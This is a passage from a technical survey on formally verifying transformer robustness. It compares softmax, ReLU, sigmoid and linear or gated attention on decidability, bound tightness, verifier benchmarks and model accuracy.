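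| Averaging | the embeddings and scores above | unlimited | undecidable |
| Averaging | the embeddings and scores above | at most n | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Averaging or softmax | fixed number of bits, periodic position embeddings | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |

The problem in the fourth row is NP-complete if one measures running time against n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if against the number of digits in n. Sälzer and colleagues also show that with a fixed number of bits and arbitrary embeddings, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

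Undecidability matters for claims that cover messages of any length, such as "this filter never accepts a message that contains a forbidden pattern". It is not an obstacle to the robustness queries in earlier sections, because they fix the number of words or image patches.

### Evidence at the scale of GPT-2

The largest related proof comes from *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, whose program heads choose positions by a fixed rule. It covers part of a model the size of GPT-2 small that decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double. The verifier took 67 seconds to prove that this part chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that each choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final hidden vector.

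The proof covers three connections in a network that the researcher modified for the purpose. On a similar task with brackets, a part extracted from the model matched the full model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. After a program head was installed in a much smaller model, ordinary retraining restored accuracy by routing the computation around that head. A proof about the head would then have shown little about the model's behavior, so later versions used training objectives that kept the head in use.

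None of these works trains a complete hard-attention language model at this scale and compares it with a softmax model, so the loss of accuracy at that scale is unknown.

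## Replacing softmax with ReLU attention

Hard attention makes training difficult because its output jumps when the winning key changes. ReLU attention has a continuous output and trains by ordinary gradient descent, because the keys no longer compete. Each weight depends only on its own score:

p_j = ReLU(s_j) / L

Here L is the sequence length, which equals the number of keys. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the weights are (0.33, 0.20, 0), which add up to 0.53, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. A robustness query fixes L, so dividing by it is multiplication by a constant. ReLU attention therefore avoids softmax's exponential and its division by a varying sum.

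Some papers use "ReLU attention" to mean a different function. In *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024), it divides each weight by the sum of its row. That sum varies with the input, so the verifier has to bound a division, as it does with softmax.

### Cubic pieces

ReLU attention is still not piecewise linear. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline*, proved that it is piecewise cubic, by counting degrees:

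1. Queries, keys and values are linear in the input.
2. A score multiplies a query by a key, so it is quadratic.
3. The ReLU either keeps the score or replaces it with 0, so each piece is still at most quadratic.
4. Multiplying by the value gives a cubic.

A ReLU feed-forward network is piecewise linear, so adding one after the attention leaves the degree at 3. In a second layer, the query, key and value are each cubic, and their product has degree 9. With t layers the degree is at most 3^t, or 531,441 for 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small. Residual connections don't change this bound. Lai and colleagues leave out layer normalization, which involves division and so is not piecewise polynomial.

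The pieces also have curved borders, unlike the flat-sided pieces of a ReLU feed-forward network. Two pieces meet where a score equals 0, which is a quadratic surface if the query and key both vary.

### What a solver has to handle

A solver can avoid expanding these polynomials by introducing a variable for every score, weight and output, so that each constraint multiplies at most two variables. The result is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints (MIQCP), the same class of problem that Liao and colleagues solve for sparsemax. It needs at most one binary variable per attention score, the same number as the shorter sparsemax encoding. ReLU attention is simpler in that no threshold links the keys. CROWN-based tools already have bounds for every operation in ReLU attention.

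Two special cases are easier:

- *Only the query varies.* As with sparsemax, the head is then piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer linear program can encode it exactly.
- *The query is fixed and the other tokens vary independently.* The output is a sum of terms ReLU(s_j)v_j / L, each depending on one token. The exact worst case is the sum of the separate worst cases. For softmax, Ataei has to repeat a calculation of this kind for many output levels, because the denominator ties the keys together.

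The problem remains NP-hard if the query and keys both vary in boxes. In Ataei's construction from maximum cut, the output becomes ReLU(u·Qu′/T)/2, whose maximum still determines the size of the largest cut. For the triangle, this maximum is 1/3.

ReLU attention has a clearer advantage in theory, because it avoids Tarski's open problem about the exponential function. Tarski proved that a decision algorithm exists for statements built from polynomials. Verifying a transformer with ReLU attention is therefore decidable, although the general algorithms are far too slow for a real network.

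### A two-key example

Take two tokens, x and 2 − x, with x between 0 and 2, and let all weight matrices equal 1. Each token is then its own query, key and value. For the first token's query, the scores are x² and x(2 − x), and the output is

(x²·x + x(2 − x)·(2 − x)) / 2 = x³ − 2x² + 2x

This is a single cubic piece. If x were below 0 or above 2, the second score would be negative and the output would be x³/2. Applying the same head again to both tokens' outputs gives x(x² − 2x + 2)⁴, which has degree 9.

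We now bound one operation at a time. Both tokens lie between 0 and 2, so each score lies between 0 and 4, each weight between 0 and 2, and each weighted value between 0 and 4. This bounds the output between 0 and 8, while its true range is 0 to 4.

With softmax, the output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays between 0 and 2 however loose the score ranges are. Ataei's certificate relies on the same fact when it uses the lowest value any key can have as a lower bound on the output. ReLU attention does not guarantee that the output stays within the range of the values.

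| Attention | Layers | True range | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0 to 32 | 0 to 512 |
| Softmax | 1 | 1 to 1.96 | 0 to 2 |
| Softmax | 2 | 1 to 1.84 | 0 to 2 |

After one layer, the ReLU and softmax bounds are both about twice as wide as the true ranges. The ReLU bound is wider in absolute terms mostly because ReLU attention's output varies more. After two layers, the ReLU bound is 16 times too wide, while the softmax bound is only 2.4 times too wide. If two tokens lie between 0 and R, this method bounds the next ReLU layer's output by R³, so the bound after a third layer would exceed 134 million.

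These figures come from interval arithmetic, which discards the dependencies between variables. Linear bounds would keep some of them. Standard layer normalization would also keep the values small, but it would bring back a division that is hard to bound.

### Narrow scores and sharp heads

ReLU weights can be easier to bound than softmax weights when score ranges are narrow. If every score varies by at most 0.1, the widths of the ReLU weight ranges add up to at most 0.1, regardless of the number of keys, whereas Ataei's limit for softmax is 0.2.

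But the comparison assumes scores of the same size, and a ReLU head needs a score of L to give one key a weight of 1. Suppose a head with 16 keys attends to one of them. The query and that key both equal 4, so their score is 16, and the other scores are 0. If the query and the key can each change by up to 10%, the score lies between 12.96 and 19.36, and the ReLU weight between 0.81 and 1.21. The softmax weight stays above 0.9999, because softmax levels off once one score is far above the others.

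A head that attends strongly to one key is easy to bound with softmax but harder with ReLU. Keys that the head ignores are easier to bound with ReLU, because if a key's score is negative for every input in the set, its weight is exactly 0 and the verifier can drop it.

### Accuracy in vision and language models

Early attempts to replace softmax with ReLU lost accuracy. In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023), Wortsman, Lee and colleagues found that dividing the ReLU output by the sequence length mitigates this loss. They trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k for 30 epochs, and ReLU attention approached or matched softmax attention for the same amount of computation. They published these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

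They also tried dividing by L^α for α between 0 and 1, with seven functions including ReLU and sigmoid. The best results usually came with α close to 1, and no function was clearly best, so they chose ReLU for its speed. They reason that softmax weights average 1/L, and dividing by L gives ReLU weights a similar size at the start of training. They call the justification mainly empirical.

Their main models also normalize the queries and keys, which would add another division for the verifier. Leaving out the normalization made little difference at the sizes they tested, though they warn that this may not hold for larger models.

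In language models, the result depends on text length. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2 small on 10.2 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. The table gives the validation loss, for which lower is better:

| Attention | 1K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.191 | 6.28 |
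| ReLU divided by L | 3.214 | 10.35 |
| ReLU, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 3.201 | 6.46 |
| Sigmoid | 3.194 | 14.50 |
| Sigmoid, adjusted shift | 3.193 | 9.59 |
| Sigmoid, adjusted shift, rescaled to sum to 1 | 3.185 | 6.18 |

At the training length, ReLU attention has a loss 0.023 higher than softmax, or about 2.3% higher perplexity. At eight times that length, it does far worse than softmax, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 removes almost all of the difference. This rescaling requires a division, which makes verification harder but keeps the model usable on long texts. The problem with longer inputs doesn't arise for a classifier with a fixed number of tokens.

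Gao and colleagues suspect that ReLU attention loses distant tokens because a key whose score falls below 0 gets no gradient. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) reports that a language model using a sorting-based variant of ReLU attention trained successfully but had a higher loss than one using softmax.

Most of the larger-scale evidence concerns sigmoid attention, which gives each key the weight σ(s_j − ln L). The sigmoid still contains an exponential, but it is a function of one input, so CROWN can bound it with two lines. Each weight stays below 1, although their sum can approach L.

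*Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026) tests sigmoid attention in models whose input is the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. Validation loss was lower than with softmax on all six test datasets, and training was up to 10% faster. In a stress test with 160 million parameters, sequences of 8,000 tokens and no limit on gradient size, training diverged with softmax but stayed stable with sigmoid. Sigmoid may suit this task because several regulators can act on one gene at once, and softmax can raise the weight on one regulator only by lowering the weight on others.

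*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that validation loss stays comparable without normalization in billion-parameter language models trained with sigmoid attention. None of these works reports training a language model of that size with ReLU divided by L.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives most of an attention head's weight regardless of the rest of the text. In the billion-parameter models, a measure of this behavior fell from 45.11% with softmax to 2.46% with sigmoid.

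Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention needs a sink for some tasks. In the task, each sequence starts with a content-free marker and contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head can output zero only by attending to something whose value is zero. The values of ordinary tokens cannot all be zero, because the head uses their content at the trigger, so it has to attend to the marker instead. Ran-Milo proved that as the error of a one-layer softmax model goes to zero, its weight on the marker approaches 1 at every non-trigger position. In a deeper model, at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

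ReLU attention solves the task exactly without putting any weight on the marker. Its scores are positive when the query is the trigger. For any other query, the scores are 0, so the weights are all 0 too. In experiments with 16-token sequences and models of up to four layers, only the softmax models formed attention sinks.

The proof extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights sum to more than some positive constant and no individual weight increases when another key is added. Sparsemax meets both conditions, so replacing softmax with it would not remove the need for a sink.

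A sink does not necessarily make verification harder. If the marker is constant and its score exceeds those of 15 other keys by at least 10, those keys together receive less than 0.0007 of the weight, and the head's output barely changes. With ReLU attention, a verifier can drop the head from the problem if it proves that every score is negative. Both proofs depend on tight bounds for the query-key products.

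### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to verify the same task with softmax and with ReLU attention. The claim that ReLU attention is easier to verify is based on its structure, and the two-layer example shows that this structure can also make verification harder. The lack of such experiments is unsurprising because, as Bollig notes, little verification research has addressed transformers so far.

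The digit classifiers of Rezazadeh and Davoodi would make a good test bed, since they are small and have published certified rates. The experiment would train several networks with softmax attention and several with ReLU attention, keeping the adversarial training and everything else the same, and check that their accuracy is similar. It would then run the same attack and verifier on each network, with the same time limit, and compare the certified rate with the share of images on which the attack failed. Without the attack, a higher certified rate could mean that a network is more robust, not that it is easier to verify.

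A comparison of ReLU and softmax attention should use the best available bounds for softmax. On the task of telling 0s from 1s, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, a ReLU model with a certified rate of 60% would look better than softmax if softmax were verified with CROWN, which certifies 20.3%, but worse if it were verified with the exact solver, which certifies 77.8%. If the verifier needs linear bounds, it should use the planes of Wei and colleagues for softmax. It should also use the same product bounds for both networks, such as the adjustable planes of Liu and colleagues.

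Two more versions would help explain the result. Sigmoid attention keeps an exponential but caps each weight at 1, and ReLU attention with rescaled weights restores the sum-to-one constraint but requires a division. If rescaling improved the certified rate, the missing constraint would hurt verification more than the extra division does. On the smallest networks, an MIQCP solver could compute the exact safe radius for the ReLU models, which would show how much of any failure comes from loose bounds. The networks should have one, two and three layers, because the ReLU bounds may be competitive in the first layer and useless by the third.

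## Using linear or kernelized attention

A head with ReLU attention still compares every query with every key. Linear attention avoids this by splitting each comparison into one factor from the query and one from the key. It is called linear because its running time grows in proportion to the length of the input. Its output is not a linear function of the input, and the original version still divides by a sum that varies with the input.

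### Reordering the sums

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, start from a general form of attention. If w(q, k) is a nonnegative measure of similarity, the output for query q_i is

y_i = (w(q_i, k_1) v_1 + ... + w(q_i, k_n) v_n) / (w(q_i, k_1) + ... + w(q_i, k_n))

Softmax attention sets w(q, k) = exp(q · k / √d). Linear attention sets w(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k), where the feature map φ turns a vector into a list of C numbers. Now φ(q_i) is a common factor of every term, so it can move outside both sums:

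y_i = (φ(q_i) · S) / (φ(q_i) · Z),  S = φ(k_1) v_1ᵀ + ... + φ(k_n) v_nᵀ,  Z = φ(k_1) + ... + φ(k_n)

S is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each entry of a value vector. Neither S nor Z depends on the query, so the program computes them once and reuses them for every query. For 10,000 tokens and vectors of length 64, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 6.4 billion (10,000² × 64) to about 41 million (10,000 × 64²).

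Linear or kernelized attention removes only the exponential of the score, so a verifier must still handle the products and the division. Each term of the numerator multiplies a query feature, a key feature and a value, all of which vary with the input. Each term of the denominator multiplies a query feature and a key feature.

The two orders of computation give the same function in real arithmetic, but they can give different bounds. A verifier that computes the weights first can use the fact that they are nonnegative and add up to 1 to bound the output within the range of the values. The fast order never computes the weights, so a user may get tighter bounds by exporting the slower order, which does, for verification.

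### What each feature map leaves for the verifier

No finite list of features reproduces the exponential exactly, so every practical φ changes the function.

The simplest feature map applies a ReLU to each entry. A mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints can then encode the head exactly, with the division written as output × denominator = numerator. This encoding needs at most 2nC binary variables for n tokens, while ReLU attention needs up to n². If the bounds allow every feature product to be 0, the denominator's lower bound is 0 and interval division gives no finite upper bound on the output. If all the products are 0 for an actual input, the network itself divides by zero.

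Katharopoulos and colleagues preferred elu(x) + 1 to ReLU because ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs. The function equals x + 1 for positive x and exp(x) for negative x. It is always positive, so the denominator is too. It still uses an exponential, but only of a single entry and only where that entry is negative. Between −1 and 0, the chord of the exponential is at most 0.08 above the curve.

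A squared score, (q · k)², has an exact finite feature map that consists of all products of two entries. The map uses no piecewise functions or exponentials, but the numerator has degree 5 in the input. The map also has d² features, so the reordering saves time only when the sequence has more than about d² tokens.

The Performer, a transformer design from 2020, approximates softmax with random features. It draws random vectors ω from a normal distribution and relies on the identity

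exp(q · k) = average over ω of exp(ω · q − ‖q‖²/2) · exp(ω · k − ‖k‖²/2)

Each feature is an exponential, so a verifier has to bound one exponential per random vector for every query and key. If the random vectors stay fixed after training, the network is a fixed function and a proof covers it. Drawing new vectors changes the network, so it needs a new proof. A proof also does not carry over to the softmax model, because the approximation error can be large. With 256 independent random vectors, the typical error of a single unnormalized weight is 8% when q + k has length 1 and 46% when it has length 2.

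Linear attention can be harder to verify than softmax attention in the worst case. Ataei computes the exact worst case of a softmax head in polynomial time when the query is fixed, because each key affects the output only through its score and its value. In linear attention, a key affects the output through all its features, which is enough to encode maximum cut, the graph problem from the section on what makes attention hard to verify. One token holds an entry u_i between −1 and 1 for each vertex, and each edge has two features, ReLU(u_i − u_j) and ReLU(u_j − u_i), which add up to |u_i − u_j|. If all the query's features are 1, the key's weight is the sum of |u_i − u_j| over the edges. This sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every u_i is −1 or 1 and the sum is twice the number of edges between the vertices at −1 and the vertices at 1.

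For a triangle, the key's largest weight is 4. If this key has value 1 and a second key has a constant weight of 4 and value 0, the largest output is 0.5. Finding the largest output for a general graph would solve maximum cut, so the problem is NP-hard with ReLU features, even when the query is fixed.

### Bounding the numerator and denominator separately

Take two keys with one feature each. The first key's feature is x, between 1 and 3, and the second's is 1. Their values are 1 and 0, and the query's feature q lies between 1 and 2. The output is

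(q·x·1 + q·1·0) / (q·x + q·1) = x / (x + 1)

which ranges from 0.5 to 0.75. The bounds depend heavily on how the verifier writes this formula:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator separately | 0.125 | 3 |
| The same, after cancelling q | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| The same, capped at the largest value | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rewritten as 1/(1 + 1/x) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first row combines the largest numerator, 6, with the smallest denominator, 2. But the numerator is 6 only when x = 3 and q = 2, while the denominator is 2 only when x = 1 and q = 1. The query cancels here only because there is one feature. With several features, q would affect the keys' relative weights.

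If the task is only to prove that the output never exceeds a constant, the verifier can multiply out the positive denominator, as with softmax. To show that the output is at most 0.75, it checks that

q·x − 0.75(q·x + q) = q(0.25x − 0.75)

is never positive, which is true for every x up to 3.

If the values vary too, even exact weight ranges lose the link between a key's weight and its value, as they do with softmax.

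### Dropping the denominator and adding gates

In a model that generates text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so S and Z become running totals. Many later designs drop φ and the denominator:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ,  y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The output is the sum of (q_t · k_j) v_j over the positions so far. This is a single cubic polynomial, so encoding it requires no binary variables, exponentials or division. As with ReLU attention, the output can fall outside the range of the value vectors, so interval bounds can loosen quickly from layer to layer.

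A running total also never forgets, so old entries interfere with new ones in long texts. The delta rule corrects this by first removing a share β_t of whatever the table holds for the current key:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) adds gates to this rule. Its layer, Kimi Delta Attention, multiplies each row of the old table by a separate forgetting rate between 0 and 1. The layer computes these rates from the current token.

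These changes improve the model's memory but make verification harder, because every step multiplies the table by new quantities that depend on the input. Even with a constant β and no gates, the output at position t is a polynomial in the inputs of degree up to 2t + 1, which is 257 at position 128. If the keys have length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1, the matrix I − β k kᵀ never lengthens a vector, but bounding its entries separately can lose this property and make the bounds grow at every step. Gates help only if the verifier can prove that they stay well below 1. If every gate is at most 0.9, an error in the table shrinks to about 12% of its size or less after 20 steps.

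Kimi Delta Attention also scales its queries and keys to length 1, normalizes its output, and uses sigmoids for β and an output gate. It has no softmax denominator, but a verifier still has to bound divisions and exponentials.

### Networks that are robust by construction

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran the same verifiers on softmax and linear attention. Their benchmark builds networks with a mathematical proof that no counterexample exists, so a failure to prove robustness is due to the verifier. SoundnessBench instead plants counterexamples to catch false proofs.

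Both attention constructions use one attention module followed by a classifier whose logits cannot change faster than a known rate L. Every entry of every token may change by up to ε.

In the softmax construction, each query has one key with the highest score. The proof bounds how much a perturbation can change the gap between this score and each of the others, and the construction requires every gap to be large enough that the same key always scores highest. The proof also bounds how far the attention output can move. If the original logit margin is more than 2L times that bound, the class cannot change. This margin condition is enough to prove robustness, and keeping the same top key only makes the attention pattern stable.

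The linear construction gives each query a dominant key, whose weight is at least ρ times the combined weight of the others. After normalization, the dominant key has a weight of at least ρ/(1 + ρ), so the output stays close to that key's value. With ρ = 9, this weight is at least 0.9, and the output can move by at most 0.2 times the largest distance between the dominant value and any other, plus 1.2 times the distance that a value can move. The construction again makes the margin large enough to allow for this movement.

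The table gives the settings and the number of proofs, with average times in brackets. The limit was 600 seconds per network.

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 17 | 18 |
| Tokens | 2 to 32 | 2 to 6 |
| Classes | 50 | 10 |
| Largest change ε | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 17 (138 s) | 18 (96 s) |
| NeuralSAT | 17 (140 s) | 18 (70 s) |
| PyRAT | 17 (6 s) | not supported |
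| Marabou | not supported | not supported |
| nnenum | not supported | not supported |

The two tools that supported both softmax and linear attention proved every instance, so linear attention did not increase the number of proofs. PyRAT, by far the fastest tool on softmax, could not read the linear networks. Verification was faster with linear attention, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because those networks had fewer tokens and classes, although they also had larger perturbations.

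Both kinds of attention got a perfect score, so the networks were too easy to reveal a difference between them. This is partly because the proofs behind the constructions use crude bounds, which require large margins. For 32 keys, the softmax construction's bound on the total change in the weights is 16 times the bound that follows from Ataei's result. A trained network may be robust by a much smaller margin and need not have dominant keys. Testing a single module also cannot show how errors build up over several layers.

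Attention without a denominator is a polynomial, and another part of the benchmark tests polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues built networks with one hidden layer that raises each unit to a fixed power, and placed the inputs close to the decision boundary. They counted a network as robust if a numerical search found no boundary point in the box, which is weaker than a proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all five networks robust at each tested degree up to 16, but only four at degree 18, three at 20 and two at 22. Three layers of cubic attention have degree 27. The comparison is rough because a power has only one input, whereas attention multiplies different quantities together.

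Because the correct answers were known, the study could also detect errors by the verifiers. Across all 225 networks, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum reported a total of eight false counterexamples, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, one verifier returned false proofs because, when a query joined several rival classes with "or", one of its routines kept only the result for the last class it checked. The developers have since fixed this bug.

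### Accuracy and recall in large models

The first linear transformers lost accuracy on some tasks. In speech recognition, Katharopoulos and colleagues measured a phoneme error rate of 8.08% with linear attention and 5.12% with softmax.

Current large models mix the two kinds of layer. *Kimi Linear*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every softmax layer. The developers trained it and a softmax-only model of the same size, 48 billion parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens:

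| Test | Softmax only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| RULER (recall from 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames (combining facts from several documents) | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid did better on most tests, so in this case the linear layers did not reduce accuracy overall. But the remaining softmax layers matter. In smaller models, *Kimi Linear* reports a validation perplexity (lower is better) of 5.77 with softmax alone, 5.65 with three linear layers per softmax layer, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The developers say that purely linear attention is limited mainly by retrieval from long texts. A softmax layer can look up any earlier token, whereas a linear layer has to compress the whole text into a table of fixed size, which makes exact copying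 difficult.

Moonshot AI kept this design for the much larger model described in *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the model uses softmax attention in 24 layers: every fourth layer up to layer 92, plus layer 93.

Another Chinese company, MiniMax, instead moved from a hybrid back to softmax. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MiniMax-01*, combined softmax layers with lightning attention, a form of linear attention. Its successor, *MiniMax-M1*, kept the hybrid, but the next model, M2, used softmax in every layer. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that the hybrid had looked as good as softmax on the standard benchmarks of the time, but showed clear deficits in complex multi-step reasoning at a larger scale.

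The M2 developers also tested a hybrid with sliding windows, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that this variant scored 72.0 on a long-context test where full attention scored 90.0. This comparison measures the effect of sliding windows, so it isn't evidence about linear attention.

The two companies used different linear layers, and the gates and delta rule may explain why Moonshot had more success. Those parts also do the most to make a linear layer hard to verify. The ungated cubic polynomial layer is the simplest to verify, but it never discards old information and suffers most from interference. Since a hybrid keeps its softmax layers, a proof about the whole model still needs good softmax bounds as well as bounds for the linear layers.

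A small classifier with a fixed number of tokens has little need for long-range recall, so it may avoid these losses. But it may also lose the speed advantage. With 16 image patches and vectors of length 64, the reordered sums take about four times as many multiplications as the original ones.
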